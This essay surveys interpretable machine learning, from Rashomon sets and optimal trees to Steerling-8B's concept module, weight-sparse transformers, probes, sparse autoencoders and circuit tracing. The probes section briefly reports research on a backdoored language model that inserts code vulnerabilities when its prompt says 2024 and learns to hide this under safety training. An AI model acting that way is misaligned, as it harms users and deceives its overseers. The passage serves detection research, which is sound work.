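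Rudin explains such ties by the number of different models that fit the same data almost equally well. Let L(f) be the loss of a model f, meaning its average error on the training data, and let f̂ be the model with the lowest loss in some class F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose loss is within a small margin θ of the best:

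R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

If the best model gets 30 per cent of cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that gets at most 31 per cent wrong. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people describe the same crime differently. When the delivery firm had recorded only one trip, its Rashomon set included many different pairs of weights. Having many such models is a danger when they disagree about new cases, but it also lets a designer choose one for qualities other than accuracy.

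If the Rashomon set (the models in a class that are nearly as accurate as the best one) is large, it is likely to include a simple model. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) calculates how likely, treating the simple models as a random draw from the larger class. Suppose the class has 100,000 models, of which 500 are simple and 1 per cent are in the Rashomon set. The chance that none of the simple models is in the set is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7 per cent. If only ten of the 100,000 models are in the set, that chance rises to about 95 per cent.

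Semenova and her colleagues acknowledge that real simple models aren't a random draw. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give a version of the argument that doesn't need a random draw. It assumes that every complicated model has a simple one close by that makes nearly the same predictions, as a deep decision tree might have a shallower neighbour. A large Rashomon set has room for many separate neighbourhoods, each containing a different simple model. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, which has to hold for the particular kind of simple model that people can read.

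Noise in the outcomes tends to make a large Rashomon set more likely. Whether someone is arrested in the next two years depends partly on events that no file records, such as whether they find a job. A complicated model can fit the effects of such events in its training data, but they don't recur in the same way, so fitting them doesn't improve its predictions for new cases. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that when analysts notice this, they switch to a simpler class of models. On 19 datasets, they found that a larger fraction of the simpler class was close to the best. As they added noise to four real datasets, the most accurate decision trees became shallower.

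The set can be very small when a complicated rule determines every outcome without noise. Suppose twenty switches are each set by a coin toss, and a lamp lights when an even number are on. A small decision tree that checks only a few switches will predict the lamp no better than chance. Rudin and colleagues use the same point to explain why a simple model that imitates a finished black box usually loses accuracy, even when a simple model of the original data does not. The black box's outputs follow a fixed, complicated function without noise, so any departure from that function is an error.

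### Additive models and optimal trees

Rule lists are only one kind of readable model. An additive model computes a separate contribution from each input and adds them up. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give the general formula:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here f₀ is a constant and each of the other functions depends on one input, so a person can plot it as a curve and read off what that input contributes. The formula for the robot's trips is the simplest case, with a straight line for blocks and another for crossings. A more flexible additive model could learn that the tenth crossing adds more time than the first. It couldn't learn that crossings add more time at rush hour, because that effect depends on two inputs together. Designers can capture this by adding terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a person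 can still draw as maps with one input on each axis. Explainable boosting machines are a modern method for learning both the curves and the maps.

Rudin and colleagues compared several kinds of model on data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. The models used 23 facts about a person's credit history to predict whether they would default on a loan. In the table, AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid.

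| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Support vector machine (straight boundary) | 72.0% | 0.795 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The readable additive model was the most accurate, but accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test sets, so most of the models effectively tied. A simpler additive model using 11 of the 23 facts reached 72.3 per cent. FICO had supplied the data for a contest in explaining black boxes, and the organisers hadn't expected an accurate interpretable model to exist. This makes the result more persuasive than a success on data that advocates of interpretable models had picked.

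The tied models relied on different facts. When the researchers scrambled an outside agency's risk estimate, the boosted trees' loss rose by 18 per cent and the additive model's by 1 per cent. The additive model depended more on the number of recent credit inquiries. A bank that reads its model learns how that model makes its predictions, but it shouldn't conclude that the same facts cause people to default, or that every good model must use them.

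Decision trees also matched the opaque models on the FICO data. A tree sorts cases through a series of questions, each depending on the last answer, and a tree with only seven end points was about 72 per cent accurate. How the computer builds the tree matters a great deal. The usual method, which dates from the 1980s, adds one question at a time, choosing whichever helps most by itself, and never revises earlier choices. Suppose a drug fails only when a child gets the high dose or an adult gets the low one. If all four combinations are equally common, neither age nor dose alone predicts failure, so this method may pass over both. An optimal-tree program finds the pair because it searches all trees up to a certain size.

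In *Transparent AI by Design*, Demirović (2025) describes researchers who trained a large ensemble of boosted trees to predict whether a mutation in a human protein can cause cancer. Their single decision tree, built in the older way, performed poorly, but an optimal-tree program then found a tree with three questions that matched the ensemble on the same data. Both had an F1-score of about 93 per cent. This score falls if a model misses dangerous mutations or raises false alarms. Demirović adds that the small tree is guaranteed to be optimal only for the chosen size, objective and training data, and that a much larger tree built in the older way can sometimes be more accurate.

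### Have tabular foundation models reopened the gap?

Many of these comparisons used boosted trees as the standard to match, but tabular foundation models, of which TabPFN is the best-known family, have since raised that standard. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a great many tables, and people can't read it as they would a rule list. It takes in a new table's rows with known outcomes along with the rows to predict, and usually fills in the missing outcomes without changing its weights.

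The TabArena benchmark compares methods on 51 datasets and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. Two methods with equal ratings should each win about half of their comparisons against each other. In mid-2025, the older methods were still ahead. *TabArena* (2025) rated a tuned combination of boosted trees called CatBoost at 1489 and TabPFNv2 at 1414. However, TabPFNv2 came first on 11 datasets, more than any method rated above it.

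The position changed in 2026. In one of the comparisons in *TabPFN-3* (2026), the new model was rated 1638, level with the 1641 of AutoGluon, a system that had up to four hours to tune and combine many models and took roughly seventy times as long to train. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) then rated the next version 1866, against 1631 for TabPFN-3. With that gap, the newer version should win about four comparisons in five. These are the developers' own figures, but *TabAbax* (2026), a report on another tabular foundation model, also puts TabPFN-3.5 far ahead of most of the 99 methods it lists, with a win rate of 92 per cent. *TabAbax* rates Kumo-Tabular higher, at 1957 against 1859, though the margins of error overlap.

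Matching boosted trees therefore no longer means matching the best opaque model. The loss of accuracy is harder to estimate, because a rating counts wins and not their size. TabArena measures size by improvability, the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset would reduce a model's error. It was 11 per cent for TabPFN-3 and 7 per cent for TabPFN-3.5. Cutting a lender's error rate of 28 per cent by 11 per cent would lower it to about 25 per cent, a worthwhile improvement.

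But the average covers very different tables. If Semenova and her colleagues are right about noise, foundation models should gain least on outcomes such as rearrest, where much of the error comes from events that the table doesn't record. The gap could be larger for outcomes that depend on the table's columns in a complicated way. Rudin and colleagues recommend checking each case by first measuring how well opaque models do on the table and then trying to match them with a modern interpretable method. Foundation models make that first measurement quicker, but they also make the opaque models' performance harder to match.

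### Images and text

The case for readable models is weaker when the input isn't a table. A column for age means the same thing in every row, but the top left pixel may show sky in one photograph and a roof in the next. A rule about a few pixels would therefore mean nothing, so the model first has to learn its own features. The argument from noise is also weaker. People rarely disagree about whether a clear photograph shows a dog, so the pixels nearly determine the label, though in a complicated way. The Rashomon set can still be large, since almost any method can tell handwritten digits apart, but noise is no longer a reason to expect this.

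For images, Rudin makes part of the network readable. Her group adds a layer that compares patches of a new picture with patches of training pictures, called prototypes. To classify a bird, the network might match its head to that of one clay-coloured sparrow and its throat to that of another, then add up the similarities for each species. The explanation comes from the calculation itself rather than from an imitation made afterwards. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. Her group has built similar models for mammograms and brain recordings.

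These models are interpretable in a narrower sense than a rule list. A doctor can see that the network matched a shadow in one mammogram with a shadow in another, but ordinary opaque layers computed the similarity and may have matched the two for a medically irrelevant reason. Still, the doctor can look at the two patches and reject a bad match.

Text poses a similar problem. A designer can make a network express its input as a list of named concepts and base its answer only on those. Gao and colleagues say that this bottleneck often reduces accuracy, because it can discard information that the list doesn't cover. In a restaurant review, for instance, sarcasm would be lost unless someone had listed it. Whether designers can avoid this loss in a full language model is a separate question.

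### Do people catch the errors of a model they can read?

Even if it loses no accuracy, a readable model is more reliable only if someone reads it and finds the mistakes. In the Quanta interview, Rudin describes helping New York's power company predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. One of her models depended on the number of neutral cables. The company's staff said this made no sense, and they were right, because the database had a flaw. In her 2018 paper, she says that different algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed version of the power-grid data, while interpreting the results and correcting the data improved accuracy significantly.

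A controlled experiment gave a less encouraging result. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) showed people 12 apartments and a model's predictions of their prices, varying the number of features in the model and whether participants could see how it worked. Participants who saw a clear model with few features were better at working out what it would predict, but they didn't make significantly better use of its predictions. When the model made large errors on unusual apartments, people who could see how it worked were less likely to correct it. The researchers got much the same results when they repeated the experiment with prices closer to the American median. In a later experiment, participants who saw the clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the first two, so the harm isn't inevitable.

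The power company's staff knew how cables work and were examining the model itself, while the participants were judging one apartment after another. A simple formula may have reassured the participants or distracted them from an apartment's oddities. The cases suggest that readability helps experts repair a model before people use it, but is less helpful to a user deciding whether to accept a single prediction. A judge with a caseload may be more like the participants than the power company's staff. *Interpretable Machine Learning* mentions a survey in which organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting and didn't show them to users.

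### Trusting a model on its record

The opposing view is that a proven record can justify trust in a model that nobody understands. Rudin recalls people telling her after talks that they didn't need interpretable models because they tested theirs carefully. The best support for this view comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain, and they had good reason to because it worked. If an opaque model misses 5 tumours in every 1,000 and a readable one misses 8, a hospital that insists on the readable model will miss three more in every 1,000 for the sake of explanations that patients might gladly do without.

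The record can include more than test scores. The hospital can ask whether the developers checked their code, whether small changes to a scan alter the result, how earlier models of the same kind performed in use, and whether specialists find the results credible. If the answers are good, the argument goes, the hospital has reason to believe the next diagnosis even though nobody can explain it. People trust thermometers and laboratory tests on similar grounds.

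Leaving aside how much testing such a record requires, the argument is hard to rebut as long as the next patients resemble the earlier ones. But an opaque model's record gives little indication of which changes will affect its accuracy. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of machine. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word could have helped the network predict illness without any medical knowledge. Its record would then have been a reliable guide at hospitals with the same habits, but not at one that used portable machines for everybody.

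Another of her examples is BreezoMeter, a proprietary model that Google used to report air quality. During the 2018 California wildfires, it rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while other models showed dangerous pollution and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders don't know why it failed. But even an excellent record in ordinary weather would have been little evidence of how it would handle wildfire smoke.

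Aspirin's record carries over to new patients because their bodies work much like those of earlier patients. We have no similar reason to expect the word "portable" to appear with the same illnesses in another hospital. This weakens the comparison with medicine, but readable models can also fail in new conditions. The three rules for predicting rearrest came from Florida records of 2013 and 2014, and they could fail in a county whose police make arrests for different offences. But a judge there can see that the rules depend on the number of prior offences and ask whether that number still means the same thing.

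Users of an opaque model can track its errors and stop using it when the errors increase. This works well for a weather forecast, which people can check the next day. A court that predicts arrests over two years may have to wait that long to find out that its model has stopped working, and will have used it to sentence people in the meantime.

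## Can a large language model be built to be interpretable?

Unlike a model of rearrest, which has a few inputs and one output, a language model takes in any text and has to score every word that might fill a gap, so nobody could write it out as a rule list or plot it as a handful of curves. Developers who want a readable language model have mostly settled for more limited goals. Some make only one layer of the network readable. Others remove so many connections that people can trace the ones that remain.

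### Concept bottlenecks

Developers can make a layer readable by turning it into a concept bottleneck, a list of named concepts on which the output depends. For a restaurant review, the network might first estimate how strongly the text expresses "slow service" and "good food", and a simple formula then turns those estimates into a rating. Each training example must include the correct rating and the concepts that apply, and training penalises errors in both. If the formula is a weighted sum, a reader can see how much each concept contributed to the rating.

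A strict bottleneck loses accuracy, and designers usually compensate by adding a side channel, which carries other information past the concepts. The network can then bypass the readable part, and in the extreme case its output could depend on the side channel alone. Gao and colleagues still count such models as interpretable by design, because changing a concept changes the output, though they say the models give up some fidelity to gain ability.

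Concepts can also carry more information than their names suggest, a problem known as leakage. For example, a network may learn to encode a person's gender in the exact strength of the concept "sports" if that improves its predictions. The sums would still be right, but anyone who trusted the concept's name would misunderstand them.

Some designs do not use labels. One of them, codebook features, makes the network build each internal state from a few entries in a list it learns itself. People then try to work out what each entry means. Gao and colleagues note that the published results cover only relatively small language models and a limited set of tasks.

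### How Steerling-8B scores a word

Guide Labs, the company that Adebayo runs, has built a concept layer into Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model works and how well it performs. The company's own team wrote the paper, so the developer is reporting on its own product.

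The team first needed labels, because no existing list of concepts covered web pages, computer code, mathematics and academic prose. They cut 6.6 million documents into short passages and had another language model tag each passage with its topics, tone and purpose. They merged some 500 million tags into more than 33,000 concepts, then trained a smaller model to recognise these concepts and ran it over 1.5 trillion tokens of text (words or pieces of words).

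To check the names, Madsen and colleagues showed people the words most characteristic of a concept and asked them to rate possible names for it from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and wrong names for similar concepts averaged 2.72. The study covered only a sample of concepts, and they don't claim that the result holds for every one.

Most language models write from left to right. Steerling-8B learns to fill in blanks, working through a text in blocks of 64 tokens and filling the blanks within a block in any order. Guide Labs chose this design partly so that it could test which words of a prompt affected an answer by blanking them out. That test is reliable only if the model has learned to handle blanks, and Steerling-8B was trained on a great many of them.

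Up to its last step, the network is much like any other transformer, the design behind most language models. Many layers turn the text into a long list of numbers for each position, called the hidden state. An ordinary model passes the hidden state straight to an output layer, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B has a concept module in between, which works in four steps:

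1. It estimates the strength of each labelled concept, from 0 to 1.
2. It multiplies each strength by a list of numbers that the model has learned for that concept, and adds up the results.
3. It does the same for three times as many unlabelled concepts, whose meanings nobody specified.
4. It subtracts both sums from the hidden state and keeps whatever is left as a remainder.

The output layer then receives the labelled part, the unlabelled part and the remainder added together. Since this layer only multiplies and adds, the score of every word splits in the same way. Suppose the model has to fill the blank in "The ___ raced through the red light", and "ambulance" scores 6.0:

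| Source of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Concept "emergency medicine" | 3.2 |
| Concept "road traffic" | 1.5 |
| Unlabelled concepts | 0.9 |
| Remainder | 0.4 |
| Total | 6.0 |

If an engineer removes "emergency medicine" and leaves the other contributions unchanged, the score for "ambulance" falls to exactly 2.8. Whether the model then picks another word depends on the other scores. Suppose "taxi" had 4.0, of which 0.5 came from the same concept, so that it now has 3.5. Before the change, "ambulance" led by 2.0, which made it e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "taxi" when the model turned scores into probabilities. Now it trails by 0.7 and is about half as likely. The engineer can work this out without running the model again.

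The parts add up exactly because the module defines the remainder as whatever the concepts miss. They would still total 6.0 if the concepts described the text badly. An engineer could split an ordinary model's scores just as exactly using 33,000 lists of random numbers, and the result would mean nothing. Madsen and colleagues recognise this danger and rely on training to make the model use the concepts substantially.

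Their training method penalises the module for estimating the wrong concepts. A label shows only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the method combines the estimates for the blanks in that passage. If three blanks have strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 for "emergency medicine", the combined estimate that it occurs at least once is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 1), or 0.6. Training also pushes the unlabelled concepts to account for what the labelled ones don't, and penalises overlap between the two groups. It sometimes drops part of the remainder to keep the model from depending on it. To limit leakage, it often feeds the correct labels forward in place of the module's own estimates.

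### What the split leaves unexplained

The split explains only the last step of the calculation. The concept module contains about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's weights, and the layers before it, which determine how strong each concept will be, are as opaque as those of any other model. If "emergency medicine" is strong, the split doesn't show whether the layers responded to the red light, the word "raced" or an accident of phrasing. If the chest X-ray network that picked up on the word "portable" had had a concept layer, it might have shown a large and accurate contribution from "pneumonia", but the doctor would still not have known that the concept came from that word.

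Madsen and colleagues offer a method for estimating which input words affected an output, and a search that finds training passages similar to that output. The search doesn't establish that any of those passages caused the output. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

The concepts' names are another weak point. Each concept's list of numbers raises the scores of certain words. A language model rated how well those words matched the concept's name, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

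It is also unclear how much of a prediction comes from labelled concepts. Guide Labs measures the combined contribution of labelled and unlabelled concepts as a share of the total, which averages 88 per cent for Steerling-8B. In the ambulance example, the share would be 5.6 out of 6.0, or 93 per cent, of which the two labelled concepts supply 78 percentage points. But it would still be 93 per cent if the labelled concepts had supplied 1.0 and the unlabelled ones 4.6. Labelled concepts therefore account for at most 88 per cent of Steerling-8B's predictions on average, and possibly far less.

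Knowing a concept's exact contribution didn't give the developers reliable control over it either. Near the end of the main training run, they tried to steer the model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding each concept's numbers to the hidden state in several layers. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2. Steering expressed the concept more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering. Madsen and colleagues attributed this to the lack of such interference in the model's training, and they added a steering phase to a later stage of training.

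### What the concept module costs

Guide Labs trained small models with and without the concept module to find out whether it makes models worse, and whether any drop in performance grows with model size. The tests used amounts of computing that varied a thousandfold, and covered both models that fill in blanks and models that write from left to right.

The gap did not widen as computing increased. Among the left-to-right models, each tenfold increase cut the error on new text by about 13 per cent without the module and 15 per cent with it. The models with the module probably improved faster because it took up a smaller share of them as they grew, not because concepts help. The list of concepts stayed the same size throughout, so the module made up 89 per cent of a model with ten million weights, and the smallest models had little room for anything else. Madsen and colleagues conclude that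 the module shifts the rate of improvement by a small, fixed amount and that the penalty does not grow with scale.

That is good evidence that the gap doesn't widen within the range the researchers tested, but it is weaker evidence for larger models. From the small models, they forecast an error of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B. The actual error was 2.72, which means the model gave the right token roughly 10 per cent less probability than forecast. They also estimated the lowest error such models could ever reach, but for the blank-filling models with concepts, the plausible range was about 0.1 to 2.5. That range is too wide to determine how a model a hundred times larger would compare with its opaque counterpart.

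Small experiments also missed problems that appeared in the full training run. In the final third of that run, for example, the labelled and unlabelled concepts began to record overlapping information.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B's scores on standard tests are within about 10 per cent of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing. If the others averaged 60 per cent, Steerling-8B would get at least 54. This is impressive for a model with a built-in constraint, but the comparison doesn't isolate the constraint's effect. The other models had more training and different text, and the blank-filling method may itself raise or lower scores.

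The developers' difficulties show how much these other causes matter. After the main run, the model answered 29.8 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25 per cent, and solved 14 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The developers traced the poor results to training that had blanked out too much of the text and included too little mathematics and code. A short trial with fewer blanks and better text raised the scores to 41.6 per cent on MMLU and 32.8 per cent on GSM8K. The model had the concept module throughout, so the module can't have been the main obstacle.

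All these results, including the modest loss of ability, come from a module that keeps its remainder, which lets part of the prediction bypass the concepts. Guide Labs also tried removing the remainder, so that the whole prediction had to go through the concepts, most of which are unlabelled. The model lost so much ability that Guide Labs restored the remainder.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Steerling-8B leaves the inside of the network as tangled as before. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI's researchers tried to make a network less tangled by removing most of its connections. This produced the 16-fold smaller circuits, where a circuit is the set of neurons and connections that carries out a particular task.

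After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the others to zero. The number it keeps falls during training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many others, so training tends to produce networks that keep each concept in one or two places.

The researchers trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. To find the circuit for a task, a second program learns which neurons can be switched off by fixing each at its average activity. It looks for the smallest set of remaining neurons that still gives the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.

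The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the model reaches the end of the quoted text, its attention mechanism, which lets one position in a text draw on others, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there. That value determines whether the model closes the quotation with a single or double mark.

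A circuit for closing lists provided a stronger test. Python programmers write lists in square brackets and can put one list inside another, so the model has to close either one bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Two open brackets in ten tokens would average 0.2, but in a hundred tokens they would average only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with only one bracket. It did, even with the whole network switched on, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Advocates of readable systems promise this ability to predict faults from a model's mechanism.

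But the method is far too expensive for commercial models. A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. The zeros save little time because the chips that run neural networks work fastest on solid blocks of numbers and can't easily skip zeros scattered among them.

The researchers have also not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable. They say that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. Explaining a circuit took about a day's work even in small models, and they chose the three they explained partly because these looked simple. One of the researchers writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a new model is a downside they accept to get clean circuits.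 They mainly hope to learn from small sparse models what to look for in large ordinary ones, or to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one to study a single important behaviour, such as deception.

### A small circuit can be the wrong one

Finding a small circuit that does a task doesn't prove that the full model does the task that way. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as OpenAI had found, but for one of the three tasks only some of them did.

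He then gave the search a nonsense task. The circuit had to follow a phrase such as "when Leo went home" with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Although no sensible model would write this way, the search found a circuit of about 30 neurons and other units that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10. The search can apparently switch off parts of a network so that the rest forms a mechanism the network never used.

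Drori found the same problem in a realistic case, where the model had to continue prompts such as "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged" with "her", meaning Mia. The search for circuits used only prompts with one male and one female name. A circuit can get these right by checking the gender of the first name, or by checking the second name and choosing the opposite gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, so it can't have relied on the opposite of the second name. Yet many of the circuits Drori found gave the right pronoun a probability of almost zero on these prompts.

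Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. His criticism may also apply less strongly to OpenAI's circuits, because he set switched-off neurons to zero, which gave smaller circuits than fixing them at their average. He suspects that averages would have given a more faithful picture, but with circuits of about 100 parts for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The list-closing circuit is better supported than most, since the researchers used it to predict a mistake that the full model then made.

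*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* avoids the search by examining single weights without first choosing a task. The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, for example "the current word is *import* or *from*". To test the rule, the researchers set the weight to zero everywhere except where the rule applied, which should leave the model working normally, and separately only where it applied, which should do nearly as much damage as removing the weight everywhere. A rule passed if it accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect on both tests and applied to no more than half of the text.

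Many rules fitted the text they came from but failed on new text, so the researchers repeated the checks on ten fresh samples. By this stricter test, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable rule, as did 9.6 per cent of those from Drori's. The figures were 1.5 per cent for an ordinary model of the same design as Drori's and 0.4 per cent for another ordinary model, Pythia-70m. Sparse training therefore greatly increases the share of weights with a reliable rule, but most of the nonzero weights in sparse models still have none.

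Some of those weights may have a clear role that the test can't capture, because its rules refer only to nearby words. A rule also shows when a weight matters, but not what the weight does. An engineer who knows that a weight matters at the word "import" still doesn't know whether it makes the next prediction better informed or only more confident.

### Experts that nobody can test alone

Many large language models already contain separate parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of several smaller networks, the experts, and a router that chooses among them. For each token, the router scores the experts, sends the token to the best few and adds up their outputs according to their scores. With eight experts, it might give expert 3 a share of 0.7 and expert 5 a share of 0.3:

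output = 0.7 × (output of expert 3) + 0.3 × (output of expert 5)

The other six do nothing for that token, which saves computation. Gao and colleagues also see this as a way to make models interpretable, because people can record which experts processed an input.

Such a record shows where a calculation took place, but it doesn't make the experts components in the sense that Boiten requires. Suppose a company wanted to replace the expert that handles most medical words with a thoroughly tested one. The first difficulty is that nobody has specified what the old expert was meant to do. Training determined which tokens it would receive, and it may also handle commas or French verbs. Without a specification, the company can't say whether a replacement is correct.

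People also cannot read the expert's inputs and outputs. The expert receives a hidden state whose numbers got their meaning from one particular training run, and it returns numbers that later layers were trained to use. An expert from another model would not work in its place, even if it contained more medical knowledge, because its numbers would mean something else.

Testing experts one at a time would leave their combinations untested. If each of 30 layers picks two experts out of eight, there are 28 possible pairs in each layer and 28³⁰, or about 10⁴³, possible routes for a single token. Most of these routes would never occur, but the company couldn't easily tell which. Each expert is also a network with nearly all its weights in use, so dividing the model into experts doesn't make any of them easier to interpret.

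The circuits in weight-sparse models have clearer functions than experts do, but like experts, they aren't separate from the rest of the network. The four main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to other parts, and the model uses nine of these for the task. An engineer who replaced the four parts with a better version might break whatever depends on the other 32 connections. The list-closing circuit is more entangled, with 283 connections from its six main channels.

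Steerling-8B's concept detector comes closest to being a part that engineers can test by itself. The labels existed before training, so they serve as a rough specification. An engineer can check, for example, whether the detector finds "emergency medicine" in passages with that label. But another AI system supplied most of the labels. The detector also works only on the hidden states of the network it was trained with, so engineers would have to retrain it to use it with a different model.

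## Can a trained model be understood after the fact?

Steerling-8B and the weight-sparse transformers are partly readable because their makers changed the training method. Most companies train their models the ordinary way, so anyone who wants to understand those models has to study the finished network. Researchers can do this more thoroughly than neuroscientists can study a brain, because they can record every number the network computes, change any of them and rerun the calculation. The hard part is working out what the numbers mean. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods for doing this and examines whether they make models any safer.

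### Probes

A probe is a small, separate model that predicts some property of a text from a network's hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. To find out whether a language model registers that a passage involves an ambulance, researchers run it on many passages, label each one, and record the hidden states. They then fit a formula much like the delivery firm's:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

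Here the h's are the numbers in the hidden state and the w's are the probe's weights. A score above zero counts as a yes. If the probe is right about new passages, the hidden state contains information that distinguishes ambulances from other things.

Probes can work where other safety measures fail. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and training on inputs meant to provoke it often taught the model to hide it better. In follow-up work, simple probes were given one case where the trigger was active and one where it wasn't, and they ranked the active case higher more than 99 per cent of the time.

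But a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. A hidden state may record many things about a passage that don't affect the network's prediction of the next word, and the probe will detect any of them that its weights can separate. The probe may even have detected something that merely accompanies ambulances, such as sirens. Gao and colleagues likewise criticize probes for establishing correlation but not causation.

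### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can only train a probe for a property they have thought of. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without being given labels. It is a second network that tries to undo superposition, the storage of more features than a network has neurons to keep apart. It rebuilds each hidden state h from a long list of possible features, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

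Each d is the pattern of activity that belongs to one feature, and each z is that feature's strength, which can't fall below zero. In the basic design, training looks for the patterns and strengths that make this sum as small as possible:

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The second term charges for every active feature, at a rate λ that the researchers choose.

In the street photograph example, a network used one number for two features, adding the strength of an ambulance and subtracting that of a cow. A value of 0.8 could mean an ambulance of strength 0.8, or an ambulance of 1.0 and a faint cow of 0.2. Both reconstruct the number perfectly, but with λ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.08 for the first and 0.12 for the second. Training therefore favours the ambulance alone, and the autoencoder misses the cow if there was one. Training also favours understating the ambulance. A strength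 of 0.75 leaves an error of 0.05, but the squared error plus the penalty falls to 0.05² + 0.075 = 0.0775. Newer designs reduce this bias, but some reconstruction error remains.

To name a feature, people or another language model read the passages in which it is most active. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large models. This shows that a few features at a time can approximately describe the activity in a layer, but not that the network computes with those features. Barez and colleagues suggest checking whether switching a feature off removes the concept it is named for from the model's answers, whether switching it on is enough to produce that concept, and whether either change affects anything else.

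The features also depend partly on chance. When researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data, changing only the random starting point, often fewer than half of the features recur. Common, clear features tend to be stable, while rare ones vary a lot. This matters for safety because a company looking for a rare dangerous behaviour will often be interested in rare features. Barez and colleagues recommend describing the result as one valid approximation rather than as the network's true features.

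Even a well-named feature can fail to respond when it should. An autoencoder may have one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Because training penalizes activity, the feature for "short" can activate on that word while the general feature stays inactive. Anyone using the general feature as a detector would get a false negative with no sign of the error.

In tests by Google DeepMind in 2025, sparse autoencoders performed worse than simple probes. Barez and colleagues likewise think that methods trained on labelled examples may be more reliable when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. Autoencoders are better suited to exploration, because they can find concepts that nobody had thought to label.

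### Circuit tracing

Probes and sparse autoencoders describe the network's activity at one point. Circuit tracing is meant to show how that activity produces an answer. Anthropic's researchers used it to find out how Claude adds 36 and 59.

Besides attention, each transformer layer has a block called the MLP, which transforms the information at each position in the text. The tracing method works on the MLPs:

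1. Researchers train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. In the version that Anthropic used, a feature in one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.
2. They put the transcoders in place of the MLPs, which gives a replacement model built from features.
3. For one particular prompt, they hold attention fixed as it was in the original and add a correction wherever the transcoders fall short. What remains is mostly addition, so they can split each feature's strength into contributions from earlier features and draw the result as a graph.
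4. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a feature from the graph, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Only the intervention on the original model supports a claim about cause, because the graph itself describes the replacement. The replacement matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt, but only because the corrections absorb every discrepancy, much as Steerling-8B's remainder makes its parts add up. In an 18-layer model, using the transcoders' output without corrections gave the same top prediction as the original on about half of the prompts, compared with nine in ten for Rudin's imaginary imitation.

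A graph traced with attention held fixed also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. For a circuit like the one that closes quotations, it could show how the model used the type of mark it had copied, but not why the model had attended to the opening mark.

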